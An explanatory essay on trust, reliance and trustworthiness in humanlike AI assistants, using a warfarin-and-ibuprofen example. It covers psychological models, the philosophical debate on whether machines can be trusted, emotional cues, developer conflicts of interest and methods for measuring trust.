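# Trust in Humanlike AI Assistants: What It Is, What Produces It, and When It Goes Wrong

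## What do trust, reliance and trustworthiness mean?

A humanlike AI social agent is a computer system that converses in ordinary language and shows social cues, such as a name, a voice, warmth or apparent empathy. Examples include general chatbots such as ChatGPT, voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Apple's Siri, and companion apps such as Replika, which offers users an artificial friend or partner. *Interactions with Pseudo-Sapiens* (Haresamudram, 2025) uses the term "social agents" because these systems have social capabilities and a limited ability to carry out tasks on their own. "Assistant" is the everyday word. ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*).

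Whether these people trust their assistants depends on what "trust" means. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, lists four things a person may mean by trusting an AI tool: that it performs well, that they could depend on it when unsure, that it is sincere or good in some way, or simply that they use it and it affects what they do.

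An example helps to distinguish these meanings. A woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has a headache and asks a chatbot whether she can also take ibuprofen. The correct answer is that she should not without medical advice, because taking the two together raises the risk of serious bleeding. She does not know that and has no quick way to check.

### Two definitions of trust

Most psychological research on trust in AI goes back to a definition that management scholars wrote for the workplace. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as one party's willingness "to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". Someone who trusts expects the other party to do a particular thing that matters to them, and accepts the risk whether or not they can check or control what the other does.

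Trust differs from prediction because it involves being vulnerable, which means having something important to lose. An employee may be able to predict with certainty that her boss will punish whoever brings bad news, but she does not trust her boss with such news, so she keeps it to herself. Trust also needs a second party. A farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain, but the weather is not a party he can trust.

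*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) applied the idea to machines such as autopilots, ship navigation systems and factory controllers. It defined trust as a person's attitude that an agent will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine.

The two definitions overlap heavily but place trust at different stages before action. Lee and See borrow a sequence from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. They count trust as an attitude and read the willingness in the older definition as an intention, one step closer to action. The woman with the headache may think the chatbot will probably get the answer right, which is an attitude, and still be unwilling to let her health depend on it. Lee and See chose their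 definition for a practical reason: an operator's workload and self-confidence also affect behaviour, and a researcher who counts the behaviour itself as trust cannot separate those influences from trust.

Li, Wu and colleagues, in *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2024), find the same division in the wider literature, where researchers usually describe trust as a willingness when the trusted party is human and as an attitude when it is a machine. For assistants, treating trust as an attitude is more useful because "reliance" can then name the behaviour. Reliance is acting on an assistant's output, or letting the assistant act, whatever the user thinks of it. Both definitions of trust describe a state of the user, which researchers can study even if, as some philosophers argue, a machine is not the kind of thing anyone can trust.

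### What makes an assistant trustworthy

Trustworthiness is the set of qualities that would make trust in the assistant, or in the company behind it, deserved. Earlier writers had proposed as many as ten such qualities, and Mayer and colleagues reduced them to three. Ability is skill in a particular domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is following principles that this person finds acceptable.

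Someone can lack ability, benevolence or integrity while having the other two. Mayer and colleagues illustrate this with a mentor at work. A highly skilled mentor who is known to be honest may have no particular attachment to a junior colleague, who might then hesitate to tell him about her mistakes. A kind mentor who does not know how the company works could seriously harm her career. Ability also varies by domain, so the question "Do you trust them?" needs to specify what they are being trusted to do. A chatbot's ability to draft an excellent letter is not evidence that it understands drug interactions.

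Lee and See adapt ability, integrity and benevolence to machines. Ability becomes performance, which covers what the system does and how reliably it does it. Integrity becomes process, or whether the way the system works suits the task. Benevolence becomes purpose, which covers why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as the designers intended. A machine's benevolence therefore depends largely on the goodwill of its makers.

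For the warfarin question, ability means that the chatbot's information about interactions is correct. Integrity means that the answer marks what is uncertain and relies on real medical sources, not invented ones. Benevolence depends on the developer. ChatGPT's free version carries advertising, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* puts ChatGPT's advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. This is not evidence that advertisers influence medical answers, but it gives users a reason, which they don't have with a pocket calculator, to ask whose interests the assistant serves.

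Everett and colleagues divide trust itself in a similar way. Performance trust is trust that an assistant is able and reliable. Moral trust is trust that it is ethical and sincere, and therefore on the user's side. The ethical part corresponds roughly to benevolence and integrity. They add sincerity, which they think is increasingly important now that chatbots have a reputation for "lying", that is, for producing false statements. Moral trust requires only that the user judge the chatbot as if it had morals or intentions, whether or not it does.

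The importance of each kind of trust depends on the system. In one meta-analysis that Everett and colleagues cite, performance predicted trust in all five categories of AI, but less strongly for chatbots and social robots than for general algorithms and automated vehicles. In a preprint covering 20 AI systems, performance was a better indicator than morality of trust in Google Maps, while the reverse was true for autonomous killer drones. Moral trust could therefore matter a good deal for an assistant with a name and a warm voice, though a weaker effect of performance does not prove that moral trust makes up the difference.

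Questionnaires often combine judgments of a system's competence and of the motives behind it in a single score. One widely used scale of trust in automation includes both "The system is reliable" and "The system has integrity". A user who thinks a chatbot gives reliable information about medicines but suspects its maker's motives can get the same total as a user who trusts the maker's motives but doubts the information.

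### From trustworthiness to reliance

Trustworthiness, trust and reliance form a chain. An assistant has certain qualities, which make up its actual trustworthiness. The user's judgement of those qualities is its perceived trustworthiness. That judgement gives rise to trust, and trust leads the user to rely on the assistant. Everett and colleagues, who base the chain on the model of Mayer and colleagues, warn that it is far from a rule, because any step can fail to lead to the next.

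Users infer trustworthiness because they never observe it directly. Psychologists have found that people judge the competence and character of others from very slight cues, often automatically, and that irrelevant features such as good looks can mislead them. Everett and colleagues argue that people extend the same habits to AI systems that they treat as social. The woman with the headache sees a fluent answer in a friendly tone, but neither quality bears on whether the answer is right about warfarin. A correct answer in clumsy prose might strike her as unreliable. Engineers have tried to make the inner workings of AI systems easier to interpret, which could give users better evidence, but studies disagree on whether this raises trust.

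How much a user trusts an assistant depends partly on the user, as well as on how trustworthy they judge it to be. Mayer and colleagues describe a propensity to trust, a stable trait that varies between people and affects trust even before they know anything about the other party. Two patients with the same opinion of a chatbot's medical knowledge can therefore trust it to different degrees. The link between judging a system trustworthy and trusting it is hard to study because questionnaires commonly mix questions about the system's qualities ("Is ChatGPT reliable?") with questions about trust ("Do you trust ChatGPT?"). Everett and colleagues doubt that the two can or even should be cleanly separated, but they point out that ratings of an AI's ability correlate imperfectly with ratings of trust in it. This suggests that perceived ability and trust are different things, although imprecise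 measurement would also weaken the correlation.

Whether trust leads to reliance depends partly on risk. Mayer and colleagues propose that a person relies on another party when trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation. This perceived risk covers only the likely gains and losses of the situation itself, not the person's opinion of the other party. A woman may therefore let a chatbot choose her dinner but not settle a question about bleeding, even though her general confidence in it is the same. Lee and See add that an operator may trust a system and intend to use it, but lack the time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

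People's reported trust in an AI system can be higher or lower than their behaviour suggests. Everett and colleagues cite a good deal of research in which people say they trust an AI system but then do not use it. They also describe a cross-cultural study in which participants reported less trust in AI moral advisers than in human ones, yet changed their own judgements by a similar amount after advice from either. Some researchers would call that persuasion, not reliance. Either way, the participants' reported trust would have been a poor guide to how much the AI influenced them.

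In the model of Mayer and colleagues, the outcome of relying on someone changes how we judge their ability, benevolence and integrity the next time. With medicines, the outcome can be very weak evidence of these qualities. If the woman takes both tablets and feels fine, she has learned little, because a dangerous combination does not harm everyone who takes it once.

### Four combinations of trust and reliance

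Suppose the chatbot wrongly says that warfarin and ibuprofen are safe to take together. The woman may trust the chatbot a lot or a little, and she may or may not act on its answer.

| | She relies on the answer | She does not rely on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **High trust** | She thinks the chatbot a good guide to medicines and takes the ibuprofen. | She thinks the same, but with so much at stake she rings a pharmacist first. |
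| **Low trust** | She doubts the answer, but it is late on Sunday, the pain is bad and she has nobody else to ask. She takes the ibuprofen. | She doubts the answer and puts up with the headache. |

People who rely on something without trusting it are easy to overlook. Mayer and colleagues noted that people may cooperate with someone they do not trust because they lack alternatives. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice, similarly note that someone may have to rely on a system they trust little. Doubting a system does not protect people from harm if they follow its bad advice. Usage figures also do not show whether people trust a chatbot, so a rise in medical questions to chatbots could reflect growing confidence or a shortage of doctors.

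The table presents reliance as yes or no. Lee and See simplify it the same way, but acknowledge that reliance often comes in degrees. For instance, the woman might treat the answer as provisional and read the leaflet in the packet before she decides.

### Too much and too little

Overtrust is trust that exceeds a system's trustworthiness, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of it. Their examples come from older kinds of automation. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* overtrusted its automated navigation system and failed to intervene when it malfunctioned, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills distrusted automated controllers and rejected them, which put the benefits of the new equipment at risk.

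Calibration is the match between a user's trust and what the system can do. Lee and See draw it as a graph, with the system's capability on the horizontal axis and the user's trust on the vertical. Well-calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, overtrust above it and undertrust below. They use "resolution" to mean how finely trust follows differences in capability. A user who trusts a novelty chatbot almost as much as a specialist medical database has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions and moments. A user with highly specific trust might trust a chatbot to explain what warfarin does, but not to check warfarin against a long list of other drugs.

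Overreliance and underreliance concern single pieces of advice. Raees and Papangelis define overreliance as accepting incorrect advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. The woman overrelies if she takes ibuprofen because of an incorrect answer that it is safe, and underrelies if she takes it despite a correct warning. Appropriate reliance is following correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice, and researchers measure it in several competing ways.

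Well-calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 of every 100 questions about medicines correctly, and a user estimates its accuracy at exactly 95 per cent. Her trust is well calibrated, but if she follows all 100 answers, she overrelies on the five that are wrong. If she rejects some at random to be safe, she rejects, on average, 19 correct answers for every wrong one. To do better, she needs some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong, and she gets none if correct and wrong answers are written in the same fluent prose.

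## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

Many philosophers hold that people can rely on a machine but cannot trust it, because trust is possible only between people, or perhaps between people and organisations. In their view, a woman who says she trusts a chatbot's advice about warfarin is speaking loosely or is mistaken. If they are right, Lee and See's definition, which covers autopilots as well as pilots, describes an elaborate kind of reliance rather than trust.

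Philosophers use "reliance" a little differently from psychologists who study automation. For the philosopher Richard Holton, relying on something to happen means planning on the supposition that it will. A person can do this despite having doubts, and can rely on objects, such as a bus timetable or a shelf, as well as on a colleague.

The dispute has reached public policy. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI technology, the companies that develop it and the wider arrangements around it. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) objects only to trust in the technology. Ryan fears that calling a machine trustworthy encourages people to see it as human and lets its makers escape responsibility for what it does.

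### Reliance plus something more

The modern debate starts from a test that the moral philosopher Annette Baier proposed in 1986. Someone we trust can betray us, but something we merely rely on can only disappoint us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* gives the example of an alarm clock, which does not betray its owner if it breaks and makes her late. A flatmate who promised to wake her and did not bother would have betrayed her.

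People can also rely on one another without trust. Immanuel Kant supposedly took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours in Königsberg could tell the time by it. If he had stayed at home one afternoon, they would have had no reason to feel betrayed, because he had never agreed to keep time for them. Most philosophers conclude that trust is reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires.

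Baier thought that goodwill distinguishes trust from reliance. Ryan borrows a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter that shows the appeal of this idea. A sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they can rely on him to behave, but they do not trust him. Karen Jones added in 1996 that the trusted person must also be moved by the thought that we are counting on them. This helps explain why trust is sometimes unwelcome, since people may mind others counting on them even though few mind others thinking well of them.

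Trust in strangers is a problem for this account, because a traveller can trust the other passengers on a night train not to rob her without supposing that they wish her well. Jones herself later gave up the goodwill account. The account leaves out too many cases of trust if goodwill means friendly feeling, and it explains very little if goodwill covers every positive motive.

Holton argued that trust differs from mere reliance in the attitude of the person who trusts. That person takes what he called the participant stance, which means treating the other party as responsible for their actions and being ready to feel betrayed if they let you down. Katherine Hawley replied that someone can rely on another person and take this stance without trusting them. For example, a man may come to rely on his partner to cook dinner every night while treating her as a responsible person, although she has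 never agreed to cook and would dislike his making it a matter of trust.

Hawley thinks a commitment is missing in that case. For her, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to do it. Their motive does not matter. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, quotes Hawley's example of a precious glass vase. If a friend who agreed to look after the vase carelessly breaks it, the owner may feel betrayed and demand an apology. If a shelf collapses under the vase, the owner may be upset, but demanding an apology from the shelf would be absurd.

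Hawley's account has counterexamples too. In one, an enlisted sailor whose ship had sunk trusted the navy rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first, since the officers were fairly safe on lifeboats while he and others were struggling in the water. He felt betrayed when the rescuers kept that commitment.

Each account raises a different problem for trusting a chatbot. For Baier and the early Jones, the chatbot would need to wish the woman with the headache well. For Hawley, it would need a commitment to give her sound advice. Holton's condition is about the woman's own stance. She could treat a chatbot as responsible, and feel betrayed by it, even if it is the wrong kind of thing to hold responsible.

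### Is trusting an AI system a category mistake?

A category mistake applies a concept to a kind of thing it cannot fit, as when someone asks what the number seven weighs. Ryan's case against trust in AI amounts to the charge that it is such a mistake. The argument has four premises:

1. To trust another party is to rely on it while expecting it to act from goodwill or from a moral commitment, so that its failure could be a betrayal.
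2. Only something that can feel can act from goodwill.
3. Only something that can answer morally for its actions can have a moral commitment or betray anyone.
4. AI systems cannot feel, and they cannot answer morally for their actions.

It follows that people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them. Ryan grants that an AI system can be competent, that people can have confidence in it, and that its users are vulnerable to what it does. Some theorists think trust requires nothing more, because they regard it as a prediction about how another party will behave. Ryan answers that, on their theory, the women would trust the sexist employer, so the theory describes reliance rather than trust.

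Several philosophers would find premise 1 too demanding. Margaret Urban Walker allows trustworthy people many motives, including pride in their role and fear of penalties for poor work. On her view, passengers could trust a bus driver who takes care mainly because he might lose his licence. Betrayal is also an imperfect test. Parents sometimes lend the family car to a teenager they think may well abuse their trust, hoping this will make the teenager more responsible. If the car comes back dented, they will probably feel disappointed, not betrayed.

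These objections weaken the premise but give little reason to think that machines can be trusted. The bus driver has duties even if he cares nothing for his passengers, and the teenager can learn to live up to what the parents expect. Hawley allows that a role can confer a commitment, so one might argue that a chatbot sold as a health adviser has a commitment to give sound advice. But a shelf also has a function, and it has no commitments.

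Premise 1 creates a more awkward problem for Ryan because it describes what the trusting person expects, and people can expect things that are false. Masotti's *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* cites a study by Colombatto and Fleming in which 67 per cent of participants thought it at least possible that ChatGPT had conscious experience. A user who believes that her companion app cares about her, and who would feel betrayed if it abandoned her, has the attitude that the premise describes. The argument therefore shows that her trust is misplaced, not that she has none, and Ryan himself writes of "misplaced trust" in such cases.

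Whether Premise 2 is true depends on what goodwill is. Ryan argues that nothing can matter to an agent that cannot feel satisfaction or suffering, so a machine that acts as though it cares still does not care. Someone could reply that goodwill is only a stable disposition to promote another person's interests, with or without feeling. Jones left room for trusting some machines when she wrote that "only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*).

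Whether a chatbot meets Jones's further condition, that the trusted party responds to our counting on it, is also less clear than it is for older machines. A chatbot may answer more cautiously if a user writes that she is about to act on its advice, whereas telling a calculator that a great deal depends on the sum changes nothing. Masotti's comparison of current AI systems to calculators, which do not treat a user's reliance as a reason to give one output instead of another, is therefore not quite fair. But the chatbot is responding to being told about the user's reliance, which falls short of what Jones had in mind if being moved by that reliance requires feeling.

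For premise 3, Ryan uses a story by the philosopher Herman Tavani about a future car with a humanlike robot chauffeur. The robot refuses to drive through a red light to get Tavani's wife to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no other choice. Today's systems learn from data and often surprise their developers, so some writers argue that nobody controls them enough to bear responsibility. But being unpredictable does not make something a moral agent. Ryan thinks an owner whose dog unexpectedly tears up the sofa can be disappointed in the dog but not betrayed by it.

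Ryan is most persuasive about who should answer for the harm. If faulty software in a self-driving car causes a crash, it would be absurd for the manufacturer to blame the car's independence. But people could speak of trusting the car and still hold the manufacturer responsible. Some philosophers propose that a patient can expect a diagnostic system to do its job, and blame its designers if it fails.

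Premise 4 is a widely shared assumption about existing systems. Masotti also assumes that AI systems lack the relevant emotions, and points to the view that emotions involve a body regulating itself to survive. Ryan restricted his argument to AI designed for limited tasks, because in 2020 he considered more general systems speculative. A chatbot that can draft a contract and discuss a bereavement doesn't fit well in the category of AI designed for limited tasks, but its wider range of abilities is not evidence that it has feelings or moral responsibility.

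### Trust without a mind on the other side

Some philosophers think the argument is wrong to start from trust between people and then ask whether machines meet that standard.

One such account defines trust as an unquestioning attitude. To trust something is to rely on it without asking whether it will fail, and to tend to dismiss the question if it arises. A climber can have this attitude towards her rope, and most people have it towards the ground. The attitude is useful because nobody has time to check everything they depend on, but it also makes people vulnerable because they have stopped looking for signs of failure. Another account requires only that a person be willing to rely on a system and plan to do so without gathering more information about its abilities.

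On either account, the woman who reads the chatbot's answer and takes the ibuprofen trusts the chatbot. If she has a high opinion of it but rings a pharmacist first, she does not trust it in this matter. People use the word "trust" less strictly in everyday talk, and psychologists would normally count her high opinion as trust. The unquestioning account also implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him as soon as they stopped checking their own clocks, the conclusion Baier's test was meant to avoid. Yet philosophers who model trust on personal relationships also think that, past a certain point, the more closely someone monitors another person, the less she trusts them.

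Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, draws on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to argue that the most basic kind of trust comes before we can form any justified beliefs. We have it towards our senses, objects and surroundings as well as towards people, so it is not reliance with goodwill or commitment added. On this view, we can properly speak of trusting things, but trust this basic seems a poor guide to whether a particular chatbot deserves our trust.

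A more practical reason to speak of trusting machines is that it lets us speak of distrusting them too. Distrusting someone involves suspecting that something is wrong, whereas we may choose not to rely on a colleague simply because she is busy. If trust does not apply to machines, distrust presumably does not either. A patient who suspects that a chatbot slants its answers towards certain brands could then say that she distrusts the company, but she could only say that she does not rely on the chatbot, which leaves out her suspicion.

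Everett and colleagues describe critics' worry that talk of trustworthy AI helps developers shift responsibility onto their systems, which some writers call "agency laundering". As indirect support, they cite a simulated drone-strike task in which people felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI system assisted them. That result concerns users' sense of their own responsibility, so it does not show that the word "trust" leads anyone to excuse a developer.

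People mean different things by "trust". Either a narrow or a wide meaning would work if everyone shared it, since they could use other words for the rest. In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier lists what he trusted before 10:30 one morning, including his phone, his taxi driver and the pilot of his plane. *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI* (2025), a survey of Africans, asked respondents what trust meant to them without mentioning AI in the question. Of the 99 answers that described trust in some kind of entity, 48 explicitly allowed for both humans and non-humans, and 29 mentioned only humans.

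Everett and colleagues also report a preprint in which participants accepted "I trust the AI" as a natural sentence but rejected the same sentence about the moon or the number five. They take this as a sign that people see AI as something that can have good intentions. The moon is a weak comparison because hardly anyone depends on it to do a job. A bathroom scale would be a better one. *Keep Trusting*, a philosophical paper on AI, points out that it makes sense to say "I trust my scale" and "I rely on my cardiologist", and that using "trust" and "rely on" interchangeably makes intuitions about trust in AI hard to test. Accepting "I trust the AI" therefore doesn't by itself show whether people see AI as a social partner or as a useful instrument.

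Even a clear result would not refute Ryan, who knows that people talk this way and thinks they are wrong. His argument and the unquestioning account can both be right, because they concern different errors. A user who stops checking a chatbot's answers may be unwise, but she has not made a category mistake. She is mistaken if she expects the chatbot to care what happens to her, even if all its answers are correct.

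Ryan accepts that users can trust the people behind a system. He argues that an eBay buyer relies on the website to work and on its algorithms to show her related products, but trusts the company to protect her from fraud. Applied to chatbots, this would make "I trust ChatGPT" short for "I trust OpenAI." Jones counted firms and government bodies among the things that have wills. Hawley had doubts about trusting groups because she thought the distinction between trust and reliance did not apply to them. *Trusting groups* (2023) argues that it does, because groups can also have commitments. A company can make promises and break them, so it is at least more plausible that a company could betray its users than that its software could.

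### Emotional displays as evidence

Assistants now produce many of the signs people use to recognise goodwill in one another. Masotti argues that this misleads users, and focuses on compassion and guilt.

He asks the reader to imagine breaking down on a deserted road with no phone signal. One stranger approaches with a warm smile and asks with concern how he can help. Another offers the same help with a blank face and a flat voice. Most people would trust the first more readily, and usually with good reason. Compassion includes a motive to relieve suffering, so someone who feels it will probably try harder to help.

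Guilt works in a similar way after a wrong. If a friend has gossiped about you and apologises in a monotone, you may doubt her promise not to do it again. Masotti cites psychological research in which apologies promoted forgiveness when they conveyed guilt. Even between people, the signal covers little beyond the wrong itself, so a guilty apology for gossip is no reason to let the friend look after your pets.

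In people, these displays are good evidence of later behaviour because the same feeling usually produces both. Some people fake compassion, but if most did, nobody would treat it as evidence. Masotti argues that a chatbot's displays lack this link to a motive. He imagines Alan, who confides his troubles to a companion called FriendGPT. The program replies that his suffering hurts it and that it will be there when he needs it, and its animated face smiles reassuringly. Alan concludes that he can count on it. Masotti uses the term "Emotions-Trustworthiness Gap" for cases like this, where a user infers trustworthiness from an emotional display that is unconnected to it.

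FriendGPT might still turn out to be dependable. Masotti replies that Alan would then be right by luck, because its sympathetic words gave him no evidence that it was dependable. This goes slightly too far, because a developer could train a companion to express concern only when it will go on to offer suitable help. Its words would then predict its behaviour whether or not it felt anything. Masotti considers a design like this and sees two obstacles. The first is that emotional signals differ between cultures, so enthusiasm that reassures an American user may not reassure a Japanese one. The more serious obstacle is that the company could still alter the companion or shut it down, however well its words matched its programming.

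Reminding users that an AI assistant is not a person may do little to stop them from treating it as one. Masotti describes a study in which researchers showed children the inner workings of Cog, a humanlike robot at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and spent half an hour explaining how it tracked eyes and imitated movements. Within minutes the children were again treating it as a playmate and competing for its attention. Masotti concedes that adults may react differently.

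His evidence is stronger for people than for chatbots. The research on compassion and guilt concerns human relationships, and he applies it to chatbots by citing other work in which people treat computers socially. That step is plausible, but it doesn't automatically hold for every humanlike cue. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie and Druga, 2024) found that 954 people were no more likely overall to trust systems described in human terms.

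### When would trust be justified?

If a warm manner is poor evidence that an assistant is trustworthy, users need to know what better evidence would be. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) call trust justified when the user has good evidence that the other party is trustworthy. She can have such evidence and still be wrong. All six authors worked at Google or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, so they were writing about companies like their own employer.

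They accept that crediting machines with motives may be a category mistake. They still use the word "trust", partly because reliance in the philosophers' sense involves predictable behaviour, and complex AI systems are often hard to predict. Such uncertainty is also central to trust between people, where it comes from their motives and commitments. An assistant's behaviour is uncertain because of its complexity and the setting in which people use it.

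Manzini and colleagues argue that a user's trust has two targets, the assistant and its developer. The user needs reason to believe that both are competent and that both are aligned with her, meaning that they serve her interests and values. In the warfarin case, the chatbot must be accurate about drug interactions and give an answer that serves the woman's health. Its developer must be able to build and test such a system, and must be willing to put her health ahead of profit. Alignment in this sense combines benevolence and integrity from the older model by Mayer and colleagues.

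An assistant can be misaligned with its users by accident or by design. Manzini and colleagues give the example of a medical assistant trained on an internet forum where amateurs discuss their symptoms. Its advice might sound convincing but be unsafe, even though nobody at the company wanted that. They also imagine a user who thinks of her assistant as a friend that books holidays to suit her, when the company has deliberately built it to favour airlines and hotels that pay for access.

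The conflict of interest in the hypothetical holiday example already exists. ChatGPT's free version carries advertising, so OpenAI earns money from advertisers whose interests can differ from those of the person asking for advice. Companion apps create another conflict. Masotti describes chatbots like Replika as machines made to maximise subscriptions, and a company that depends on subscriptions gains when a user becomes attached, even if the attachment isn't good for her.

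Masotti reports that many Replika users were greatly distressed after the company that owns the chatbot removed certain features. They may have thought of the chatbot as a partner with whom they had their own relationship, but the company could change it without their consent. The case shows why a judgement about the assistant alone is incomplete. It does not prove that the company acted in bad faith, since a firm can have good reasons to remove a feature.

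*Relationship Between Trust in the Artificial Intelligence Creator and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Saffarizadeh, Keil and Maruping, 2024) reports four randomised experiments on how users' trust in an AI system's creator carries over to the system. More trust carried over when the creator could steer the system, and less when users could steer it themselves or when it was more autonomous.

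The pattern is reasonable. A company's character is good evidence about an assistant if the company controls what the assistant does, and matters less if the user is in control. But users may misjudge who is in control. Someone who has chosen her companion's name, face and personality may feel that she controls it, and so give little thought to the company, which can still change it overnight. The experiments did not test this possibility, but it would follow if feeling in control has the same effect as being in control.

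A theoretical model from the business school INSEAD is consistent with this. In the model, described in INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human-Like AI Undermine Trust?*, people who see little agency in a system base their trust mainly on its designer, while people who see a lot of agency base it on the system itself. The model also predicts that people will fear betrayal more from a system that seems to make its own choices, so a humanlike design could lower trust as well as raise it.

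Manzini and colleagues look for evidence of trustworthiness in three places, starting with the design of the assistant. Developers should test whether it is safe and capable and study how people respond to it, since tests of the software alone would not show whether users mistake a friendly tone for expertise. Manzini and colleagues would keep some humanlike features. For example, a tutor that seems friendly may help a child learn calculus without misleading her about what it can do.

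Besides good design, users need evidence about the company's practices, because developers cannot foresee every use and assistants collect a great deal of personal information. The company can publish what it has tested, set up an internal team to look for faults independently of the people who build the product, and monitor problems after release. Its claims should be precise enough for others to prove them false, such as a published error rate on questions about drug interactions rather than a statement like "We take safety seriously."

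However, companies have reasons to present themselves well, and Manzini and colleagues cite tobacco companies that misled customers about the risks of smoking. Although they work for an AI company, they conclude that outside bodies, such as regulators and independent auditors, must check what companies say and give users a way to seek redress. Their conclusion leaves open how strict the checks should be.

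Outside checks can change what a user needs to believe. A hospital patient may know nothing about the staff's motives but still feel confident because doctors need licences and the law punishes negligence. Some philosophers call this "confidence" or "assured reliance" to distinguish it from trust. If the woman with the headache had enough evidence that someone competent and independent had tested the chatbot's medical answers, and that the company would pay for serious failures, she could rely on it without forming any view of its feelings or its maker's character.

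No AI assistant offers complete assurance of this kind. Manzini and colleagues treat safety documents as a signal of trustworthiness rather than proof, because the systems are too complex for anyone to remove all uncertainty. Companies may also have legitimate reasons to keep some information secret, so outsiders may not see everything relevant to a risk. Even tests that regulators require can mislead. Volkswagen, also on the list of companies that betrayed their customers, sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

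It can also be hard to tell who is responsible for an assistant. One company may develop the underlying model without foreseeing that another will turn it into a health assistant, and the second company may be unable to inspect the model. An audit of either company alone would leave part of the system unexamined. Its findings could also become outdated, because an update can change the assistant's behaviour while its name and voice stay the same.

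## How can one tell whether trust is well placed?

An independent test can show how often a chatbot is right about drug interactions. To find out whether people trust it too much or too little, researchers also have to measure how much its users trust or rely on it. They use questionnaires, a game played for money, experiments in which people receive advice, and records of real conversations. Most of these methods do not show whether that trust or reliance is justified.

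### Questionnaires

Everett and colleagues compare 12 questionnaires on trust in AI, ranging from 3 to 40 items. Typically, people rate how much they agree with statements, and the researcher averages the ratings. The trust in automation scale (Jian, Bisantz and Drury, 2000) has 12 statements, including "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive".

Some of the other questionnaires include statements about familiarity or enjoyment, such as "I have already used similar systems" and "I like using the system for decision making". If researchers count these toward the total trust score, the score could rise just because people have got used to chatbots or enjoy them more.

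Researchers check a questionnaire partly by calculating Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when people who rate one item highly tend to rate the others highly. One three-item scale reaches 0.97. This shows that its items measure something in common, but not what that is. Someone who simply likes the assistant might agree with both "I am confident in the AI assistant" and "The AI assistant is reliable", which are two of the three items.

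The psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman designed a questionnaire that measures different kinds of trust separately. Its 16 items are words and short phrases, such as "skilled" and "authentic". Ratings of capability and reliability measure performance trust, while ratings of sincerity and ethicality measure moral trust. *Could Generative Language Models Have Moral Trustworthiness?*, by Malle, describes a newer version with five dimensions. He and Ullman asked people to sort 41 trust-related words and phrases into as many groups as they liked. About three-quarters made four or more groups, and the words formed five clusters: competent, reliable, ethical, transparent and benevolent.

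Scoring different aspects of trust separately can reveal differences that an overall score hides. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), participants judged human and robot advisers who recommended either action or inaction. When the advice was to act, overall trust in the two kinds of adviser did not differ detectably, but participants trusted the robots' capacities more, rating them 5.15 on average on a scale up to 7, compared with 4.66 for the humans.

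Malle also reports that about 20 per cent of people decline to judge robots on moral trustworthiness, and that more decline when the robot looks simple. Someone who agrees with Ryan that a machine cannot be sincere cannot accurately rate its sincerity from 0 to 7. If the questionnaire does not let her decline, the researcher will record a number that doesn't represent her view.

Even a perfect trust questionnaire would not by itself show whether trust is well placed. If users rate their trust in a medical chatbot at an average of 5 out of 7, nobody can say whether that is too high, because the score does not correspond to any particular rate of correct answers. A researcher can get closer by asking users how many of the chatbot's next 100 answers they expect to be right, then counting how many are. Researchers can also give people assistants of different quality and check whether the better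 ones get higher ratings.

### The trust game

Experimental economists measure trust by what people do with money. Unlike a questionnaire, their trust game gives people something to lose. One player receives a sum, say £10, and may send any part of it to a second player. The experimenter usually triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to give back. If the first player sends £6, the second receives £18. The first player ends up with £13 if the second returns £9, but only £4 if the second returns nothing. The amount sent measures the first player's trust, and the share returned measures the second player's trustworthiness.

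Some researchers have put an AI system in the second player's place. Everett and colleagues see this as a problem because AI systems are unlikely to value money as people do. A human second player is tempted to keep the £18, and the sender bets that he will resist. A chatbot has no use for £18, so the sender has to guess how someone programmed it to behave. She may also wonder who gets the money it keeps. If she thinks a technology company does, she might send little because she dislikes the company.

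Even between two people, the amount sent in the game partly reflects generosity and willingness to gamble. The game also concerns a narrow kind of trust, since an assistant that always shares money fairly could still be unable to answer questions about warfarin.

### How far advice moves people

Experiments on advice are closer to the way people use assistants. The participant answers a question, sees the assistant's advice and then answers again. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this order. When the answer is a number, researchers can calculate the weight of advice:

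weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

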